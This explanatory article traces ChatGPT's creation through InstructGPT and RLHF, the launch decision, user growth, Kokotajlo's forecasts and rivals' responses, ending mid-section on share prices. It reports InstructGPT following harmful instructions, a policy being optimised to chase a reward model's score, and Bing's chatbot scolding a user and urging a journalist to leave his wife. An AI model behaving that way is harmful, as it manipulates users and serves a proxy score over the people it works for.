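# The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the generative AI boom

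## How ChatGPT was built and why OpenAI released it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, put it online on 30 November 2022 as a free public test. More than a million people used it within five days, and its launch is usually considered the start of the boom in generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code, sound or video. The reaction surprised OpenAI, partly because most of the technology was already available. Software developers had been able to pay for much the same model for almost a year. For ChatGPT, OpenAI gave the model some extra training in conversation, added a simple chat page, and opened it to everyone, a decision many of the company's staff doubted.

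### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of human writing to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and predicts again. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from web pages, Wikipedia and books. It could translate, summarise and compose, but Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that OpenAI found it tricky to make it produce exactly what a user wanted.

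The difficulty comes from the training goal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. When asked the purpose of a list in some computer code, it gave four multiple-choice options and picked none. Both replies are reasonable guesses about how a page of exercises might continue. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Users could get better results by putting a few worked examples before the request, but that took skill.

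### InstructGPT and reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human judgements. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was developed in work on simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers had since used it to train models to summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to nearly the full range of prompts that customers wrote.

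OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured how well applicants spotted sensitive text, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers', and how well they replied to delicate requests. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, roughly three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Most prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT in the Playground, OpenAI's test page. Over 96% of the data was in English.

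Training then went through three steps.

1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors themselves, because customers of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom typed plain instructions.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score.
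3. The model from the first step wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. PPO limits how far a single update can shift the model's behaviour.

Rankings are an economical way to collect judgements. Four ranked answers give six pairs to compare, and nine give 36. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

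loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and the rejected answer a 1, it in effect estimates a probability of σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73 that a person would prefer the first answer, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores further in the right direction. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. OpenAI therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

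A reward model is only an approximation of the people who ranked the answers, and a language model that chases its score without restraint may drift into text that scores well and reads badly. In the third step OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model from the first step. OpenAI set β to 0.02, but even a β this small can produce a large penalty because the logarithm adds up over every token. If an answer has 100 tokens and the new model makes each of them twice as likely as the first-step model did, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 × log 2, or about 1.4, which is enough to cancel the one-point lead in the example above.

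The training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect the researchers call an "alignment tax". Mixing in more training on ordinary text prediction during the third step reversed most of the decline. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second.

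Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

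Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the contractors were simply rewarding a model built to their own taste by asking a second group, who had produced no training data, to judge the outputs. That group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The finding is solid for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made in 2021, but it is weaker evidence about the wider public. The training contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one person each to limit costs. The improvement was also uneven. InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when the models were instructed to be respectful, about as toxic without that instruction, and far more toxic when they were instructed to be toxic. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions because the contractors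 had prioritized helpfulness during training. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that finished training in early 2022 and belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it used the same method as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, helped by suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. To train the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times.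 The post does not include the number of trainers or conversations, so outsiders cannot compare the scale of the work with InstructGPT's.

The launch post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers to a request about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT first stated that he died in 1506 and then answered as if the visit had happened. Several of ChatGPT's behaviors came from the raters' rankings without anyone planning them. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that nobody had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but the raters had ranked it highly.

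John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who worked on the chatbot, told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests were not much different from those of the earlier models, but that it was better at inferring what people meant and let them get what they wanted through back-and-forth conversation. His colleague Liam Fedus credited the conversational data with a large effect. Neither gave a measurement, and the public got the new training and the free chat page on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to ChatGPT's appeal.

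OpenAI also built a filter, separate from RLHF, to detect toxic text and stop it before it reached the user. Such filters learn from labelled examples. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME magazine investigation (Perrigo, 2023), reported that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages for labelling to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. About three dozen people in three teams labelled the passages for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

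The companies dispute parts of this. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70, that pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan work went into a tool that became part of ChatGPT, and said that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Perrigo had payslips and internal documents as well as interviews, which makes the lower pay figures hard to dismiss. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said this was because of a separate OpenAI order for images that included illegal categories, but workers said their managers had blamed bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The InstructGPT contractors were a different workforce, and 17 of the 19 who answered a survey agreed that their pay was fair.

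### The decision to launch

People at OpenAI trace the chatbot to different but largely compatible beginnings. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) starts with WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers; the team liked its conversational interface and connected a similar one to GPT-3.5. Kahn gives the chatbot project a research purpose, since dialogue supplies the constant feedback that reinforcement learning needs. *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the product's head, begins with a hackathon and a volunteer team that built prototypes for meetings and coding, but testers used each one for everything else. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) that the company had talked about a chatbot before it sold access to GPT-3, and returned to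 the idea after watching developers chat with its models in the Playground.

Early trials gave little encouragement. The team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed every one of them daily. Fedus recalled to The Verge that about 10% used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, which the team later took as a sign that people would keep using it. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers did not know what they were supposed to talk about.

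According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted on Willison's blog (2025), Altman and his colleagues decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on tools for particular fields. That effort stalled, in part because OpenAI lacked the right data to train expert bots, and the alternatives failed to catch on inside the company. Meanwhile, the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion was drawing wide attention to generative AI. In November OpenAI reversed course, which Brockman likened to a Hail Mary, a desperate last throw in American football. In The Verge's smoother account, the team debated building narrower tools and Schulman argued against them.

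The main reason to wait was GPT-4, the next model, which OpenAI had finished training around August. OpenAI's staff had grown used to it and no longer thought much of GPT-3.5. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a New York Times column based partly on anonymous sources inside the company, that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Meta's failures were another reason to wait. Its chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and in November it withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it was generating false research. Some at OpenAI wanted a more polished product before taking the same risk.

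But Roose reported that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and thought an older model could collect feedback to improve the new one. Altman also told Stratechery that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would have felt to newcomers like a machine passing the Turing test, in which a computer holds a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one. He preferred to introduce the interface first with the weaker model. Altman did not mention the fear of a rival in that interview. It is the less flattering motive, but Roose reported it just two months after the launch, which gives it some weight.

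Accounts also differ over who made the final decision. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman pushed for an early release alongside Altman, had the deciding vote, and made the final call with two weeks of November left. Altman told Stratechery that most people were against it and that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it.'" Both men favoured release, so the accounts differ mainly over who had the final say, and the only available evidence is participants' memories. Mid-November is the better-supported date for the decision. Roose reports that staff received the order then, 13 days before the launch, and the team told The Verge that it cancelled its Thanksgiving plans for a two-week sprint. Altman thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November, but he was speaking more than two years later and was unsure.

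Doubts about the model persisted until the night before the launch. On a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, by then its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist in 2022, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Turley said on the same episode that the team had resisted adding features, such as chat history, and training for two more weeks because it wanted feedback as early as possible. At about the same time as Sutskever's test, OpenAI changed the name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to ChatGPT.

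The team judged ChatGPT's safety by comparing it with other models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced the same unwanted outputs they found in ChatGPT. Staff and outside groups tried to break ChatGPT, and Schulman said limited evaluations had shown it to be somewhat more factual and safer than the other models. This argument holds for the model alone, but it leaves out the change in audience from developers who paid for access to anyone with a web browser. Agarwal conceded afterwards that ChatGPT's popularity had turned known problems into critical ones.

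OpenAI called the release a "research preview", a free test to gather users' feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. Inside the company it was a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to present it as a product launch, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. The label fit expectations there, as most people guessed that ChatGPT would attract no more than tens of thousands of users. It also lowered the standard the system had to meet. Agarwal told Heaven that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. The launch on 30 November consisted of a blog post and a few tweets from Altman. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it, according to a November 2023 report that Willison quotes.

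## User growth, and who had expected it

ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days and kept growing quickly. Two months after the launch, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, and by the end of 2026 OpenAI counted about 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's staff had expected far fewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, an outsider, had come closer in some respects. In August 2021 he described a coming wave of chatbots and "insane" hype by 2023.

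### The first two months

Bloomberg reported in February 2023 that surges of users had frequently overloaded ChatGPT. On 1 February OpenAI announced a pilot subscription at $20 a month, while keeping the free version. In *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), OpenAI promised subscribers access even at peak times, faster replies and earlier access to new features. Plus still cost $20 a month in December 2026, though by then OpenAI also sold a Pro plan at $100 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

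UBS published an estimate on the day OpenAI announced Plus that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, meaning people who used it at least once in the month. The Cyprus Mail reported that the bank drew on data from Similarweb, a web analytics firm, which showed about 13 million unique visitors on an average day in January, more than double the December level. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years. UBS's analysts could not recall a faster start by any consumer app in 20 years of following the internet.

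The estimate of 100 million users in January depends heavily on how often people came back. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days is about 403 million daily visits, so 100 million users would have visited on four days each, on average. If the average was eight days, the same traffic would mean only about 50 million people. Traffic data can also count one person with a phone and a laptop as two. Similarweb's figures are good evidence that use was growing very fast, but weaker evidence for the widely reported total of 100 million.

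### From 100 million to 1.2 billion a week

OpenAI usually reports weekly users, a stricter measure than UBS's monthly one, because someone who visits once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about a quarter of the weekly counts. At a developer conference in October 2025, Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). If UBS's January estimate was roughly right, ChatGPT's monthly audience must have grown later in 2023, since 100 million weekly users imply a larger monthly total.

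The table gives the later weekly user counts that OpenAI or its executives announced. These figures come from Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*, Fortune (2025), Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* and eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Those for the most recent months come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

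| Date | Weekly users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | Willison |
| About August 2024 | 200 million | Maginative |
| February 2025 | over 400 million | Fortune |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Digital Watch |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Digital Watch |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Digital Watch |
| February 2026 | about 900 million | eWeek |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | The News in Data |
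| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | The News in Data |
| Early December 2026 | about 1.2 billion | Faisal |

OpenAI chooses when to publish these numbers, and outsiders cannot audit them. Its executives have also sometimes spoken more loosely. In April 2025, after a new image generator became popular for imitating the style of the film-maker Hayao Miyazaki, Altman suggested that the user base had doubled within a few weeks and that one in ten people in the world used OpenAI's systems. That would be about 800 million people, and OpenAI did not announce that many weekly users until October. He may have been including people who used ChatGPT less than once a week.

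The billionth user is hard to date for a similar reason. CTV News reported that on 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users" of its models, without specifying whether the count was weekly or monthly. On 8 September its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* of more than a billion weekly users of "our products", which include the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* later applied the figure to ChatGPT alone. The News in Data dated the milestone to August, because reports of it ranged from 6 August to the middle of the month.

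The next 200 million users came quickly, although OpenAI's first announcement of 1.2 billion referred to "our collective" users, which again might cover several products. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs the consumer business, gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). OpenAI was still giving 1.2 billion in December, but the figure is so round that growth could have stopped in the autumn or continued by tens of millions without changing it.

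Monthly estimates come from outside firms. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. The News in Data put the May estimate at about 1.1 billion. OpenAI had announced 900 million weekly users in February, which would mean that roughly four in five monthly users also used ChatGPT in a given week. That share is high, which may partly be because the weekly and monthly figures were produced by different methods. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had 662 million monthly users in May, while Google announced 900 million.

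Whether ChatGPT still holds a speed record depends on the number of users chosen as the milestone. It reached a billion weekly users in about 44 months, while TikTok took 49 months to reach a billion monthly users, Instagram 92 and Facebook 103. But Meta AI took only 20 months and Gemini 41, by their makers' monthly counts. Meta and Google had put these assistants into products that billions of people already used, such as WhatsApp and Android phones, while OpenAI had to attract people to a new website. The News in Data also found that TikTok had more users than ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years. That comparison uses monthly users for TikTok and weekly users for ChatGPT, and it counts the users TikTok absorbed from the app Musical.ly in 2018, which may help explain why it seems to contradict UBS.

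Most users do not pay. In December 2026 OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users. In February it had reported more than 50 million, but Faisal points out that this number left out business plans. The Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, reports more than nine million paying business users for that month. Adding them brings the February total to about 59 million, so the increase by December was roughly 70% rather than a doubling.

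### What OpenAI's staff expected

Some of the employees who knew about the launch started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee's account in an article that Willison (2023) quoted. ChatGPT had at least one million users within five days. Staff later turned the phrase "low-key research preview" into laptop stickers.

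The guesses were reasonable, since neither the early trials nor sales of nearly the same model to developers had suggested that demand would be so high. These employees knew the technology better than almost anyone, but that knowledge did little to help them predict how many people would want it once it was free and easy to use.

OpenAI's later expectations were too high rather than too low. The company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), which drew on a report by The Information. US media partly blamed competition. Missing a target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than losing a bet, though, because companies often set targets they expect to be hard to meet.

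In early 2023, more than half of the traders surveyed by JPMorgan Chase named AI and machine learning as the technology most likely to disrupt markets over the next three years, up from 25% a year earlier, as Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. revolution is here*. The increase is only a rough measure of ChatGPT's effect, because image generators such as Stable Diffusion had also drawn attention to AI in 2022.

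### Kokotajlo's scenario, year by year

Kokotajlo was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, when he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He attached no probabilities, admitted to making up many details, and expected reality to diverge quickly from his account. He reviewed the result in a 2026 interview with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). By then he was well known as the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. He had an obvious interest in judging his predictions favorably, but Collier raised several of his misses, and OpenAI's user figures allow a separate check on what he wrote about adoption.

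He expected companies in 2022 to fine-tune large models to answer questions correctly or hold an engaging conversation, which is close to what OpenAI did with InstructGPT and ChatGPT. He thought the chatbots would be fun but erratic, with few important uses, and that people would pay for them as entertainment even though intellectuals would consider them shallow. He was too early in expecting the leading models to learn from images and video as well as text, since the first ChatGPT handled only text.

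His predictions for 2023 are the most impressive. "The hype is insane now," he wrote, predicting that investors would pour money into start-ups whose products mostly did not work yet and that commentators would argue over whether the models had common sense. He also expected revenue to cover training costs within about a year. Collier counted this as a success, citing training costs above $100 million and OpenAI's annualised revenue of more than $2 billion by the end of 2023.

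He predicted that in 2024 the hype would begin to fade and growth would slow, because chatbots would already have captured most of the people who enjoyed talking to them. But ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to 200 million in the summer of 2024 and over 400 million by February 2025. Kokotajlo and Collier did not discuss this error, although it is the one most directly relevant to ChatGPT. He had made a similar mistake in OpenAI's betting pool. He foresaw the product and much of the excitement around it, but expected it to attract only enthusiasts, most of whom would soon be using it. The user figures don't show whether the hype faded, because people can keep adopting a tool after the excitement about it has passed.

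They did discuss other errors in Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024. He had written that nobody would train substantially bigger models and that the chip shortage would ease. Some companies did train bigger models, and the shortage got worse, in part because new chip factories took longer to build than he had assumed. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would eventually split the internet into rival ideological territories. He conceded that he had "basically missed" on this, though he thought its true scale was hard to know because the people running AI propaganda do not publish their results.

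He did better on the technology of 2025. He wrote that making models bigger would no longer be the fashion, and that developers would instead let them run for longer before answering, in what he called "bureaucracies", arrangements in which several model calls divide up a task and check one another's work. Developers now call such systems agents. He wrongly imagined companies training models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy. They mostly used mathematics, coding and web research instead. An AI called Cicero had played Diplomacy at a human level in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, but only against people who did not know they were playing a machine.

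He wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." In his chapter on 2022, people had dreamed of an assistant that could take the instruction "Buy me a USB stick", compare a few options and buy one. In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. Forlini reported that OpenAI at first limited Dots to the $100 plan, partly because they needed so much computing, and opened them to Plus subscribers on 2 December. The prediction held up, although most ChatGPT users still did not pay for a plan that included Dots.

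Kokotajlo told Collier that he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users for 2026 and that the real number was "already billions". His prediction was too low, but "billions" is harder to support. Sensor Tower's May estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude add up to about two billion monthly users, and that total counts people more than once if they used more than one of the chatbots. ChatGPT alone did not pass a billion weekly users until August.

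### How much one good scenario proves

Collier, who called the predictions "frighteningly accurate", asked how much they should increase her trust in his later forecasts. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He attributed the accurate predictions to working out the next obvious step from existing technology, and said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

A simple tally of the scenario's correct predictions overstates how impressive they are, for two reasons. First, the predictions depend on one another. Someone who sees that a text predictor can become a chatbot, that a chatbot can work through a problem in notes to itself, and that several such models can work together has one good idea that produces correct predictions for several years. Second, many of the claims are too vague to score. Kokotajlo himself said that his predictions about chip factories were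 not quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were.

Selection matters too, because people remember a scenario from 2021 that turned out well and forget the ones that did not. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary forecaster has a 2% chance of writing something this accurate by luck. If 50 such people each wrote a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. One success among 50 attempts would therefore be weak evidence of its author's skill, while a success by the only person who tried would be much stronger evidence. Kokotajlo anticipated part of this objection in 2021. He challenged anyone who held his errors against him to produce an equally detailed scenario from the same year that had done better, and wrote that he knew of none that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. If few other people wrote such scenarios, luck would be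 a less likely explanation for his accuracy, but there would also be little to compare his scenario with.

His record also varies by subject. He was strong on what language models would be able to do and in what order, but weaker on chip supply, propaganda and the number of people who would use chatbots. His success with model capabilities is a reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his forecasts of how society will respond. Kokotajlo also cautioned that *AI 2027* packed more technological transitions into fewer years than the 2021 scenario, although the shorter time span should make it easier to get right.

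## How rivals and investors responded

Generative AI was attracting money and attention before ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic had built chatbots that they kept from the public. Within four months of the launch, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese search company Baidu had all released chatbots, at least to some users. Investors began to sort companies by what they stood to gain or lose from the technology. It is unclear how much of this ChatGPT caused, because several of the companies had started preparing earlier.

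### The boom before ChatGPT

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in September. In August the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a similar program that people could download and run on their own computers. In October Stability AI raised $101 million, and Jasper, which sold marketing copy written with OpenAI's models, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had raised $580 million that spring. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was larger than any of these. It had announced $1 billion in 2019 and later added $2 billion that stayed secret until January 2023, according to Kahn.

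Google had presented LaMDA, a language model trained for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. It became widely known in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient, which Google denied. That August the company let small groups try a few restricted demonstrations. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that a company of Google's size faced more reputational risk than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. A chatbot could also reduce Google's search revenue, which was $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, because a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.

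Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. In March 2023, it said that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it generally avoided work that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. It said it had started to offer Claude to customers now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. Google and Anthropic gave these explanations after ChatGPT's success, when each had an interest in presenting its delay as prudence. But LaMDA's restricted demonstrations and Claude's absence from the market fit their explanations.

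### The first four months

In December 2022 Google reportedly declared a "code red". The New York Times reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected several teams to respond to ChatGPT. Pichai later said he had not issued the code red himself.

Microsoft announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, with as much as $10 billion in new capital. Kahn reported the terms from documents seen by Fortune. Once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its total investment of $13 billion. Its share would then drop to 49% until it had made $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also share 49% until they had earned about $150 billion, after which the profits would go to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The investment was large for OpenAI but only about 15% of Microsoft's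 pretax profit over the previous year. It also gave Microsoft a chance to challenge Google in search, where Google had more than 90% of the market and Microsoft's Bing about 3%.

Microsoft presented a Bing chatbot on 7 February and let in testers from a waiting list. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March. Testers soon found that it became erratic in long conversations. It insisted to one that the year was still 2022 and scolded him for disagreeing. It told Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed very long sessions and on 17 February limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was open about wanting to provoke Google, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

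Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing event. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. On 8 February, after Reuters pointed out the error, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 8%, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. The report came a day after Microsoft's presentation and just as Google held an AI event that disappointed many viewers, so the fall probably reflected a wider worry that Google was behind in a technology that threatened its main business. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*, Alphabet at first looked like a potential loser from generative AI but later joined the rise in technology shares. Nvidia,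 which makes most of the chips used for AI, had by then gained 150% since the launch.

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered them to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the models online for anyone to download. Meta had trained them between December 2022 and February 2023, so it is unclear from the timing whether ChatGPT prompted the project. Mark Zuckerberg's decision at the end of February to set up a new product group for generative AI looks more like a response to ChatGPT.

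Anthropic began offering Claude to businesses on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and its Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% during the event. Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Bard was based on LaMDA, which Google had held back for 18 months before ChatGPT's launch.

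### OpenAI's own code red

In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier to strong reviews. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

Anthropic, which had held Claude back from release in 2022, went public before OpenAI. Its initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest by any company, according to Croucher (2026) in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that OpenAI planned to go public in 2027.

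### Investment and chip sales

Private investors put $170.9 billion into generative AI companies in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. The 2024 edition reported $25.2 billion for 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. Annual investment appears to have grown roughly fiftyfold from 2022 to 2025, though totals for past years can change between editions.

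Private investment in AI as a whole took longer to rise. According to Stanford HAI, it fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023. Rising interest rates were hurting start-ups of all kinds, and in the first year after ChatGPT's launch investors mostly moved money to generative AI from other kinds of AI. The total did not pass its 2021 level until 2024, when it reached $151.5 billion. It then more than doubled to $344.7 billion in 2025.

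A few deals account for much of the recent growth. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025, equal to almost a quarter of that year's $170.9 billion in private generative AI investment. American companies received $163.6 billion of the total. The survey counts private investment but not Chinese state funds, so it understates spending in China.

Nvidia's sales to data centres are a useful second measure because they show what companies paid for equipment. In the last quarter Nvidia reported before the launch, these sales were $3.83 billion, only 1% more than in the previous quarter, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service. A year later Nvidia (2023) reported $14.51 billion. The table compares the same quarter in each year; the 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate that Nvidia reported in 2025.

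| August to October | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.83 billion | +31% | DIGITIMES |
| 2023 | $14.51 billion | +279% | Nvidia |
| 2024 | about $30.8 billion | about +112% | calculated |
| 2025 | $51.2 billion | +66% | Nvidia |
| 2026 | $107.6 billion | +110% | Nvidia |

By 2026 the quarterly figure was 28 times its level before the launch and made up about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The steep rise began by the summer of 2023, when quarterly sales had reached about $10.3 billion. The timing allows for ChatGPT to have been a cause, but by then customers had also seen GPT-4 and the first rival chatbots, and sales figures cannot separate the effects of these releases.

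### What happened to share prices

Share prices react faster than budgets, so they offer a better chance of isolating the launch's effect. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies whose employees did work that ChatGPT might speed up with companies whose employees did not.

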